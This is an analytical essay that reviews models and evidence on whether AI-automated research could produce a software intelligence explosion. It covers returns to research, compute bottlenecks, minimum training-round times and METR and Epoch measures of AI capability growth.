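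His fourth objection concerns physical limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and new factories cost billions of dollars. These are strong reasons to doubt endless growth in hardware, but a software intelligence explosion doesn't need better chips. It is limited by how efficient software can become on existing ones. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes room for 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement after full automation, equal to 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress. The upper figure is ten billion times the lower one, which is itself a millionfold gain, so the range reflects uncertainty more than measurement. Still, Thorstad gives no reason to think that the limit is just above human level.

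The last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources that go into it. Thorstad cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence rises only in proportion to the logarithm of computing power, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow far faster than exponentially.

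Models that use L = CA avoid this objection because they count AI labour instead of intelligence. Ord regards the resulting "labour explosion" as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. But extra labour may achieve little if the systems aren't capable enough. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

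They also don't know whether including intelligence would raise or lower r. Smarter researchers might be worth far more than additional ones, which would raise r. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, in which case measuring progress by intelligence would lower r.

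## Would limited computing power or unautomated work stop the acceleration?

Even if r is above 1 and better software keeps enlarging the AI workforce, the extra AI researchers may run short of computing power to test their ideas, or of people to do the work that AI systems can't yet do. Whether either shortage stops the acceleration depends on how well AI labour can make up for it.

### A hundred times the labour on the same chips

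The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one input can replace another. More exactly, it is the percentage by which a laboratory that minimises its costs would raise its ratio of computing power to labour if labour became 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of research labour, L, and one unit of computing power for experiments, K. A standard formula for the amount of research it does is

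F = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows what happens if labour grows a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed.

| σ | Research with 100 times the labour | Research with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | no limit |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
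| 0 | no change | no change |

When σ is 2, researchers can largely make up for missing experiments by thinking harder about the ones they run. When σ is 0.5, a hundred times the labour only about doubles the research, and more labour adds almost nothing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites estimates from other parts of the economy that imply a σ of about 0.45 to 0.87. If these estimates held for AI research, unlimited labour would speed it up by a factor of 2 to 100.

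A ceiling of this kind normally rules out a singularity, because ideas keep getting harder to find after research effort has stopped growing. A burst of progress is still possible, as it is when r is below 1. Suppose software efficiency doubles every six months today, β is 1, and abundant AI labour immediately raises research effort to its ceiling. If the ceiling is 32 times today's effort, the first doubling takes about eight days. Progress returns to its old pace after five doublings, which take a little over eight months in total instead of two and a half years. If the ceiling is only twice today's effort, progress returns to its old pace after one doubling, which takes just over four months instead of six. A σ below 1 is therefore compatible with both a burst that many people would call an intelligence explosion and a speed-up that hardly anyone would notice.

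### Two answers from the same laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made a first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. The price of computation fell sharply relative to wages over that period, so they could measure how far the companies shifted from labour towards computing power.

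Their first specification treats all research computing power alike and gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, since an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. It gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

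The answers differ because the relevant price fell in one specification and rose in the other. In the first, it is the price of computing, which fell, and companies bought far more computing per employee, as they would if it could replace labour. In the second, it is the price of a full-size experiment, which rose because the largest models grew faster than computing got cheaper. If the price of a computation halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Companies kept paying for such experiments as they became more expensive relative to wages, which suggests that labour was a poor replacement. In this specification, better algorithms don't reduce the computing power needed for experiments near the frontier. They make a given experiment cheaper, but they also let companies train more capable models, and an experiment near that new frontier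 uses as much computing power as before.

If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and computing power makes up two-thirds of research spending, r has to exceed 3. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect holds the number of full-size experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs in the second specification. They warn that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a quite different figure from Epoch AI, that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's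 research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10 per cent. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ, but nobody knows whether the ratio stayed constant.

The first estimate is also less robust than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They report that computing power and labour were substitutes in every check, but σ fell to 0.89, which is below 1, when they calculated computing prices differently. In the formula above, that value would still let research go about 300 times as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote a year later, calls their findings inconclusive.

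### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Chan and colleagues conclude from this limited evidence that a software intelligence explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They don't know whether experiments have to grow that way.

Forethought argues that neither limited computing power nor unautomated work would necessarily stop the acceleration. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets them run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. They might also learn to extrapolate from ever smaller models. Forethought points out that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world could run fewer near-full-size experiments, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the supply of AI chips.

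That is good evidence against a σ of zero, but it doesn't show that algorithms would have improved as quickly if models had stayed the same size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites work by Gundlach and colleagues in which training efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, a laboratory might therefore invent algorithms that it can't run at the scale where they help most. But researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large models because they expected more chips, and might look for different ones if they expected no more.

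The evidence on small experiments is mixed. A University of Chicago team reviewed the literature, ran some tests, and found that the largest past advances took a great deal of computing power to develop and validate (Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*). *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that small runs can already guide research on model design if researchers use them carefully. They are less useful for research on training data, because their results don't reliably predict results at large scale.

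Better researchers could also waste fewer experiments by choosing more promising ideas, designing better tests and stopping failing runs early. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher matched the best employee instead of the median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the usual economic estimates can't measure this effect because they compare workforces that differ in size, not ability.

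Computing power evidently doesn't limit weak AI researchers on small projects, though it could once they improve. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that research agents with much more powerful chips wrote papers that scored no better in automated reviews, averaging 4.26 compared with 4.51 on the weaker chips. The paper attributes this to the agents' poor experimental design, an area where AI systems still have a lot of room to improve.

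Forethought's best guess is that σ for AI research lies between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of chips makes little difference at first and a large one later. Multiplying labour by 100 speeds research up 6-fold at the bottom of the range and 10-fold at the top. Multiplying it by a million speeds research up 24-fold at the bottom and 1,000-fold at the top. The shortage would then affect how far an explosion goes much more than when it begins. If σ is close to zero, however, the supply of chips for experiments would limit the pace of progress, and automating research would hardly change when any advance arrives. Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective compute for training rises at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

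Laboratories could narrow this range. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### The work left to people

Human labour can also be the scarce input. As in Aghion and colleagues' model of the economy, the tasks left to people can hold back everything else, which economists call the Baumol effect. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last such task will be checking the work of AI systems. It claims that even if AI does 99 per cent of the work, the 1 per cent that is essential human oversight prevents a singularity. The paper relies on a result by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti that automation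 can cause explosive growth only if it removes every weak link in production.

But research could still speed up enormously before it reached that limit. As AI systems take over more tasks, people can concentrate on the ones that remain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives the maximum speed-up if a fixed number of people do the remaining tasks and AI labour on all the others is unlimited. If AI systems can do a share α of the tasks, research can go at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times as fast, where σ now measures how readily one research task can replace another.

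| Share of tasks left to people | Limit if σ is 0 | Limit if σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 134,000 times |

Even with 1 per cent of the tasks left to people, research could in principle go at least a hundred times as fast. For research to keep accelerating after that, AI systems would have to keep taking over the remaining tasks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about the wider economy, concludes that slow automation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because automating the final tasks also removes the final bottlenecks. Slow automation could prevent it only if the hardest tasks needed many orders of magnitude more resources than the easiest. If full automation is possible, the work left to people is mainly a reason to expect a later date.

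Uneven automation could also produce what *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls a growth spurt, which ends when the algorithms that AI systems can't improve hold back the rest.

### Capability and efficiency

Models that count AI labour in a single unit imply that enough copies of a weak system could match the best researcher. Ho and Whitfill illustrate this problem with GPT-2. Tadepalli addresses it by separating capability, the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, from efficiency, their output per unit of computing power on those tasks. Efficiency includes doing the tasks better as well as doing them with less computing power.

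Acceleration needs improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the speed of research. When people still do half the tasks and σ is 0.61, research can never go more than about six times as fast. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. A laboratory with 1,000 people and enough chips to run the equivalent of 9,000 more can never do more than 10,000 researchers' work, however many tasks AI systems learn to do.

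Each of the two kinds of progress has its own r, and both have to exceed 1. For efficiency, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli puts the growth rate of efficiency at 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold growth) and that of research effort at 0.86 (about 2.4-fold), which gives an r of 1.07.

Capability returns are the rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks, divided by (1 − σ) times the growth rate of research effort. Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers how fast that share shrinks from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Tadepalli removes the part of the horizon's growth that came from more computing power and assumes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work, which gives capability returns of 3.45.

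| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulated draws, with inputs taken from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. In 49 per cent of the draws, both returns exceed 1 and an explosion follows. Only the efficiency return falls short of 1 in 37 per cent, only the capability return in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent. Tadepalli says the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support a precise one.

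The capability estimate is less secure than it looks. The 60 per cent figure comes from only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours. Either fitting the same curve to every task longer than one hour or setting σ to zero would cut capability returns to about 1.4, and doing both would cut them to about 0.5. Nobody has estimated σ for research tasks. Tadepalli takes the value of 0.61 from *GATE*, which calls its treatment of human and AI labour "quite simplified".

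The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Learning its true value would remove 45 per cent of that uncertainty, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. Tadepalli's rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the highest, which is based on how quickly openly available models have become cheaper to run at a fixed score on science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Used alone, the highest estimate would give efficiency returns of about 1.36. The lowest, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, would give about 0.1. The central estimate is close to 1 partly because of how Tadepalli weighted these sources.

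The model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power used to train new models and run experiments, so it doesn't cover the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. Tadepalli partly accounts for this by counting experimental computing power as an input in the highest growth rate for research effort, 1.15 a year, which would put efficiency returns at 0.8. Other factors that the model leaves out could make an explosion more likely. It treats AI systems that choose research directions better than any person as merely more efficient, and it never reaches full automation.

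The capability estimate matters for timing because it implies how quickly people's share of the work would shrink. If people still do half of the work, their share would fall to 1 per cent in about a year and a half at the recent pace, or in 3.4 years if the stock of chips stopped growing and only software improved. If the estimate is instead fitted to tasks longer than one hour, those times become about 4 years and 8.5 years.

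The 49 per cent, by contrast, doesn't show when an explosion would happen, because an explosion in Tadepalli's model means that progress eventually keeps accelerating, however long that takes. If efficiency is the limit, β is 0.5 and efficiency starts out growing at 0.92 a year, a singularity would take about 31 years with efficiency returns of 1.07, and about six years with returns of 1.36. If automation had already made progress ten times as fast at the start, both times would be a tenth as long.

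## How does the time each round of improvement takes change the forecast?

In the equations in the last two sections, every improvement speeds up research as soon as a researcher finds it. In practice, a developer first has to build the improvement into a new model, train the model and put it to work. The generation time is how long one such round takes, from a system to the successor it helps build. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, the forecast no longer has a singularity, though it can still include a period of very fast growth.

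### Solomonoff's infinity point

Chalmers took the speed explosion from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and Solomonoff reasoned that it would halve every two once machines did as much computer science as people. Two equations describe the loop:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on new machines. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has. If c stayed at 1, x would double every four years. But cheaper computing adds researchers, who make computing cheaper still, so c reaches infinity, by Solomonoff's figures after 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years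 if R is 0.1 and 21.51 years if R is 0.01.

Solomonoff expected ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain to cost $100 million by about 2025. If spending were $10 million a year (R = 0.1), growth in his equations would reach infinity around 2036. He took this to mean that the equations would break down before then, but he still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. But the machines would also need a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take from 1 to 50 years.

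Ord's simpler version uses the same numbers as Chalmers's speed explosion, in which doublings take 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, for a total of four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips, the first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, but every later one also takes three months. Growth then becomes a fast exponential, and the first ten doublings take 5.25 years.

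| Shortest possible doubling | Ten doublings (a thousandfold rise) | Thirty doublings (a billionfold rise) | Growth per year at the fastest pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | no limit |
| One month | 4.3 years | 6.0 years | 4,096-fold |
| Three months | 5.25 years | 10.25 years | 16-fold |
| Six months | 7.0 years | 17.0 years | 4-fold |

The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), found that a model of this kind still has a singularity if total computing power grows only with the square of accumulated knowledge. If computing power grows in proportion to knowledge, the model produces only exponential growth.

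### Faster than every exponential, but never infinite

Even without a minimum time per round, super-exponential growth doesn't have to reach infinity. Ord shows this by replacing the power law with a general equation:

dA/dt = f(A)

where f can be any function that stays positive. When the stock is at level A, it grows by f(A) per unit of time, so a small gain dA takes dA/f(A). Adding up these times over every level from the starting point A₀ to infinity gives

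t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If the total time is finite, there is a singularity at t*. For example, if f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, the total time is 1. If f(A) is A, the time to reach level A is ln A, which grows without limit as A increases, so there is no singularity.

Growth is super-exponential whenever f(A)/A rises without limit, and A log A meets that condition. But the time to reach level A then rises with log(log A), which also has no upper limit, although it climbs extremely slowly. The solution is

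A = A₀^(e^t)

If A starts at 2 and time is in years, A reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and about 27 quadrillion after four. This is the doubly exponential growth that Kurzweil saw in computing. Moravec (2003) found in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that a slightly stronger law, with the logarithm squared, brings the singularity back.

An A log A law could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity grows in proportion to the logarithm of A. Ord finds this plausible but fragile, since slightly stronger diminishing returns would remove the effect. Growth of this kind is therefore a narrow special case in continuous equations.

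Forecasters also can't tell from data alone whether the finite-date condition holds, because it depends on f at every level up to infinity and researchers can measure f only over the range that AI has already covered. A measured growth exponent above 1 is some evidence for a singularity, but slower growth at higher levels could still prevent one. An exponent below 1 doesn't rule one out, because f might rise faster at higher levels.

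### Improvement in separate rounds

Suppose improvement comes in separate rounds, and each round adds f(A) to the level A at which it began. If f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, the level after successive rounds is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The level grows very fast, but it is finite after any number of rounds. With the same f(A), the continuous equation would reach infinity at the end of the first round, when the version with rounds has only doubled.

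The difference arises because A can become infinite by a certain date only if a single round adds an infinite amount or infinitely many rounds fit in before that date. No round adds an infinite amount. Ord therefore proves that a singularity requires both that the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and that the gains add up to infinity.

A singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total is finite. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, adding a single point per round is enough to reach infinity after two years. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on shrink too slowly for a singularity, however much each round achieves, because their total grows without limit.

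The time each round takes, or generation time, is easy to confuse with doubling time. If every round in the A² example takes six months, A doubles once in the first round and almost eleven times in the fifth. Its average doubling time falls from six months to about 17 days and keeps falling towards zero. But because each round still takes six months, A never becomes infinite. A shrinking doubling time is therefore evidence of super-exponential growth, but not of a singularity.

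Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. Someone used to the power law would take this for hyperbolic growth and calculate a date when the measure becomes infinite. But if the rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure grows about 310-fold in a year and never becomes infinite. Hyperbolic growth could produce similar rates of 10, 15 and 30 per cent a month at three monthly readings, which would fit a power law exactly and put the singularity one month after the last reading. The two patterns differ only in the middle reading, and noise in a real measure could easily hide that difference.

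### A fixed delay before deployment

Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a delay to Jones's equation. In their model, the size of the AI workforce depends on deployed software, which is a fixed time behind the newest software, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the newest software. They prove that any fixed delay prevents a singularity, whatever the value of r. Over a period as long as the delay, all the AI systems doing research run software that existed before the period began, so they can improve the newest software by only a finite amount.

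With a delay of three months and an r of 1.39, the logarithm of software efficiency eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. For example, if efficiency had already doubled 20 times, it would take about six more months to reach 40 doublings. Without the delay, the same r and β give the singularity after 17 months described earlier.

The theorem also applies to a one-day delay. By the same formula, the logarithm of efficiency would then double about every two days, and the lack of a vertical asymptote would make no practical difference to people living through it. The length of the delay therefore matters far more in practice than its existence.

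Li and colleagues also caution that their proof doesn't cover systems with a second feedback channel that works instantly. Developers can apply some improvements, such as better prompts, without training a new model. But these still take time to write and test, so an instant channel seems unlikely.

### How short training could become

For the most powerful models, the longest part of a round has often been pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Forethought says pretraining can occupy large data centres for several months, but argues that this would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. Suppose a training run takes two months and researchers make training 30 times as efficient. The developer could use a threefold gain to cut the run to about three weeks, and the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable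 model. Developers would have a strong reason to choose shorter runs, because a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was ready.

Forethought adds that training runs could eventually approach zero duration if each can be somewhat shorter than the last. Ord's theorem shows that this isn't quite enough for a singularity. For example, runs of 60, 30, 20, 15 and 12 days, continuing in the same pattern, approach zero duration but still take unlimited time in total. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum, and notes that Forethought doesn't claim the improvements could continue forever.

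Making training faster also uses up progress that could have made models better. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much this slows acceleration. It assumes that software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to a growth exponent of 1.2. Developers have to use one further doubling to halve the training time, so the pace doubles only after six doublings, and acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. The estimate also assumes that a run needing half the computation can finish in half the time.

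The delay is much longer if full automation arrives suddenly, before developers have shortened their training runs. The note models this case with a simple spreadsheet in which progress starts at about ten times its 2025 speed.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months to singularity without retraining | With a first run of 30 days | With a first run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
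| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The spreadsheet still produces a singularity because it treats retraining as continuous and sets no minimum time for a round. A minimum would remove the singularity, but the table is still a rough guide to the delay. In the middle row, changing the first training run from 30 to 100 days moves the date by six months. A forecaster who predicts the date of an explosion by counting from full automation therefore also has to predict how long training will take by then.

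### From human pace to machine pace

Generation times vary widely between feedback loops. In Ord's examples, developing the next technology for printing circuits on chips takes decades, designing better pretraining takes months, and improving a model's scaffold (the software that lets it use tools and work in steps) can take seconds. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. An agent that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold might make some gains, but it would probably run out of them soon if the underlying model stayed the same. Ord therefore considers a minimum generation time particularly likely.

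He describes an explosion in four phases. At first, human researchers drive progress and growth is exponential. AI systems then take over more of the work and shorten the rounds, so growth is super-exponential for a while. Once the rounds are about as short as they can get, growth becomes exponential again, but it is now driven by machines and much faster. Finally, the room for improvement runs out and growth levels off.

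The third phase is exponential only if every round improves the system by about the same percentage. Ord finds this quite plausible but offers no measurements. In the model with a fixed delay, growth stays super-exponential when r is above 1, because each round has a larger workforce than the last and achieves a larger percentage gain. So a minimum generation time removes the singularity in both models, but whether growth then becomes exponential depends on the returns to research, which are still uncertain.

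### What remains of the forecast

A forecaster who accepts a minimum generation time can no longer use the singularity as the date of the explosion. For the first three and a half years, the curve whose doublings can't be shorter than three months is identical to the curve with no minimum. Someone who fitted a hyperbola to that period would get a perfect fit and predict that the quantity would become infinite six months later. It would actually rise fourfold in those six months.

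The forecaster also has to choose how large a rise counts as an explosion, as with an ordinary exponential. If a round can't take less than three months, a billionfold rise comes five years after a thousandfold one.

But there is still a period of very fast growth, and it begins on the same date. In the same example, progress is eight times as fast as at the start after three and a half years, so a year's progress at the original pace takes about six weeks. This meets the definition of an intelligence explosion used here. The date is the same for any minimum of three months or less. With a minimum of a year, however, progress could never be more than twice as fast as at the start.

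The distinction matters for predicting how far AI gets by a given date. It also matters when a forecaster reports t* as the date of the explosion, because that date assumes that rounds can keep getting shorter without limit. For someone who wants to know whether AI progress could become dangerously fast, the distinction is mostly a technicality, since no modeller expects literal infinity. Ord points out that if AI systems made research ten times as fast, with no change in the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would take a year.

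The length of a round is also easier to observe than r, at least for the companies, which know when each of their training runs started and finished. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report how long each round takes, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it. Over time, these reports could show whether rounds are still getting shorter or are already close to a minimum.

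## Has AI capability grown exponentially, and does the answer depend on the measure?

Outside forecasters can't see how long each round of improvement takes, so they judge the pace of AI progress from test results and the resources developers use. Unlike a population or a bank balance, AI capability has no natural unit, so the same series of models can show exponential growth on one scale and linear growth on another.

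### How METR measures the length of a task

The best-known series is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled person. METR gives people and models the same self-contained tasks, which a program can score. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. One task, training a simple classifier, takes a person about 45 minutes. Another takes about eight hours and involves speeding up a tool for testing financial trades, an example given by Understanding AI.

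METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks. It measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), people typically make about four attempts at each task. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate.

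Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes. α reflects the model's ability, and β measures how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. At the time horizon, h, P is one half and the left side is zero, so

h = 2^(α/β)

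If β is the same for every model, as in Nguyen and Fithian's baseline version, the time horizon doubles each time α rises by β. The horizon therefore grows exponentially when α rises at a constant rate.

Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always completed about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

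### The doubling time since 2019

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for GPT-5, a factor of about 5,400, according to figures from Understanding AI. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the calculation with more long tasks and without some flawed ones.

| Models released | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
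|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revision changed some models' horizons by more than half, raising GPT-5's by 55 per cent and lowering that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent. The gap between the two grew from about four doublings to almost six, although neither model had changed.

A shrinking doubling time could mean that growth is super-exponential, or that it switched once to a steeper exponential. METR compared different curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola or a straight line. More recent evidence also gives little support to a doubling time that keeps shrinking. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) for METR's update of November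 2026. This is slightly longer than the 89 days in the table, though METR had changed the tasks again.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the faster pace is temporary. It predicts that growth will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. By November 2026 the time horizon was still doubling almost twice as fast as the long-run average.

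Some of the speed-up could come from measuring task difficulty in human time. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI systems between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this range between 2023 and early 2025, but the fast pace continued afterwards. On the revised tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months.

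The trend is less sensitive to errors in the human timings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts, small samples and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that affects only long tasks would change the growth rate. For example, if METR's stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

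### The 16-hour ceiling

The series has become less reliable as models have improved. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range covered by only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks are public, so a developer could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. A reply to the post argues that the exponential trend also rests on the preceding six years and on similar trends in other datasets. That is a good defence of the trend, but it doesn't make any single recent estimate more reliable.

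Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would take more than a year to grow from the bottom of that second interval to the top.

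In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This is probably the least certain point in the series. Even in the January suite, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it put at eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

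### An index that rises in a straight line

The Epoch Capabilities Index merges scores on many benchmarks into one number. Like METR's curve, it uses item-response theory, a branch of statistics that estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Nguyen and Fithian explain that Epoch AI doesn't tie the index to an outside quantity such as human working time. The index can therefore combine very different benchmarks, but a point on it has no everyday meaning.

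Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 11 November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high, or about four months of progress at the earlier rate. One record is weak evidence that the trend has changed, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a METR finding that Anthropic's progress on the index is now roughly twice as fast as before.

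A steady 14 points a year is linear growth, and a percentage rate would be meaningless because the index's zero point is arbitrary. But METR's α also rises linearly when the time horizon grows exponentially, so the index and the time horizon could be measuring the same progress.

The choice of measure also affects estimates of the growth exponent, p, in the equation dA/dt = kA^p. The same steady progress means that p is 0 if A is Epoch AI's index and 1 if A is METR's time horizon. The models and their test results are identical in both cases, so the data can't be used to determine which value is right. Modeling the research loop requires a scale on which twice the score means twice the research, and neither METR nor Epoch AI designed its scale that way.

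### Computing power and algorithms

The problem of scale mostly disappears for computing power, which can be counted in arithmetic operations. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year, doubling every five and a half months. This is exponential growth in a natural unit. But computing power is an input to AI capability, and it has grown largely because developers increased their spending, which they can't keep doing at the same rate for long.

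Algorithmic efficiency has the same natural unit, since it measures savings in operations. The table gives the four estimates behind Tadepalli's average.

| What researchers measured | Improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Running openly available models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold |
| Training language models to a fixed level of performance | 2.7-fold |
| Training image classifiers to a fixed level of performance | 2.5-fold |
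| Improvements to language models that work equally well at any scale | 1.09-fold |

Efficiency doubles about every seven months by the highest estimate and about every eight years by the lowest, so the growth rates differ more than tenfold. Part of the difference is statistical, because the highest estimate comes from a small number of models over less than two years, and its 90 per cent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

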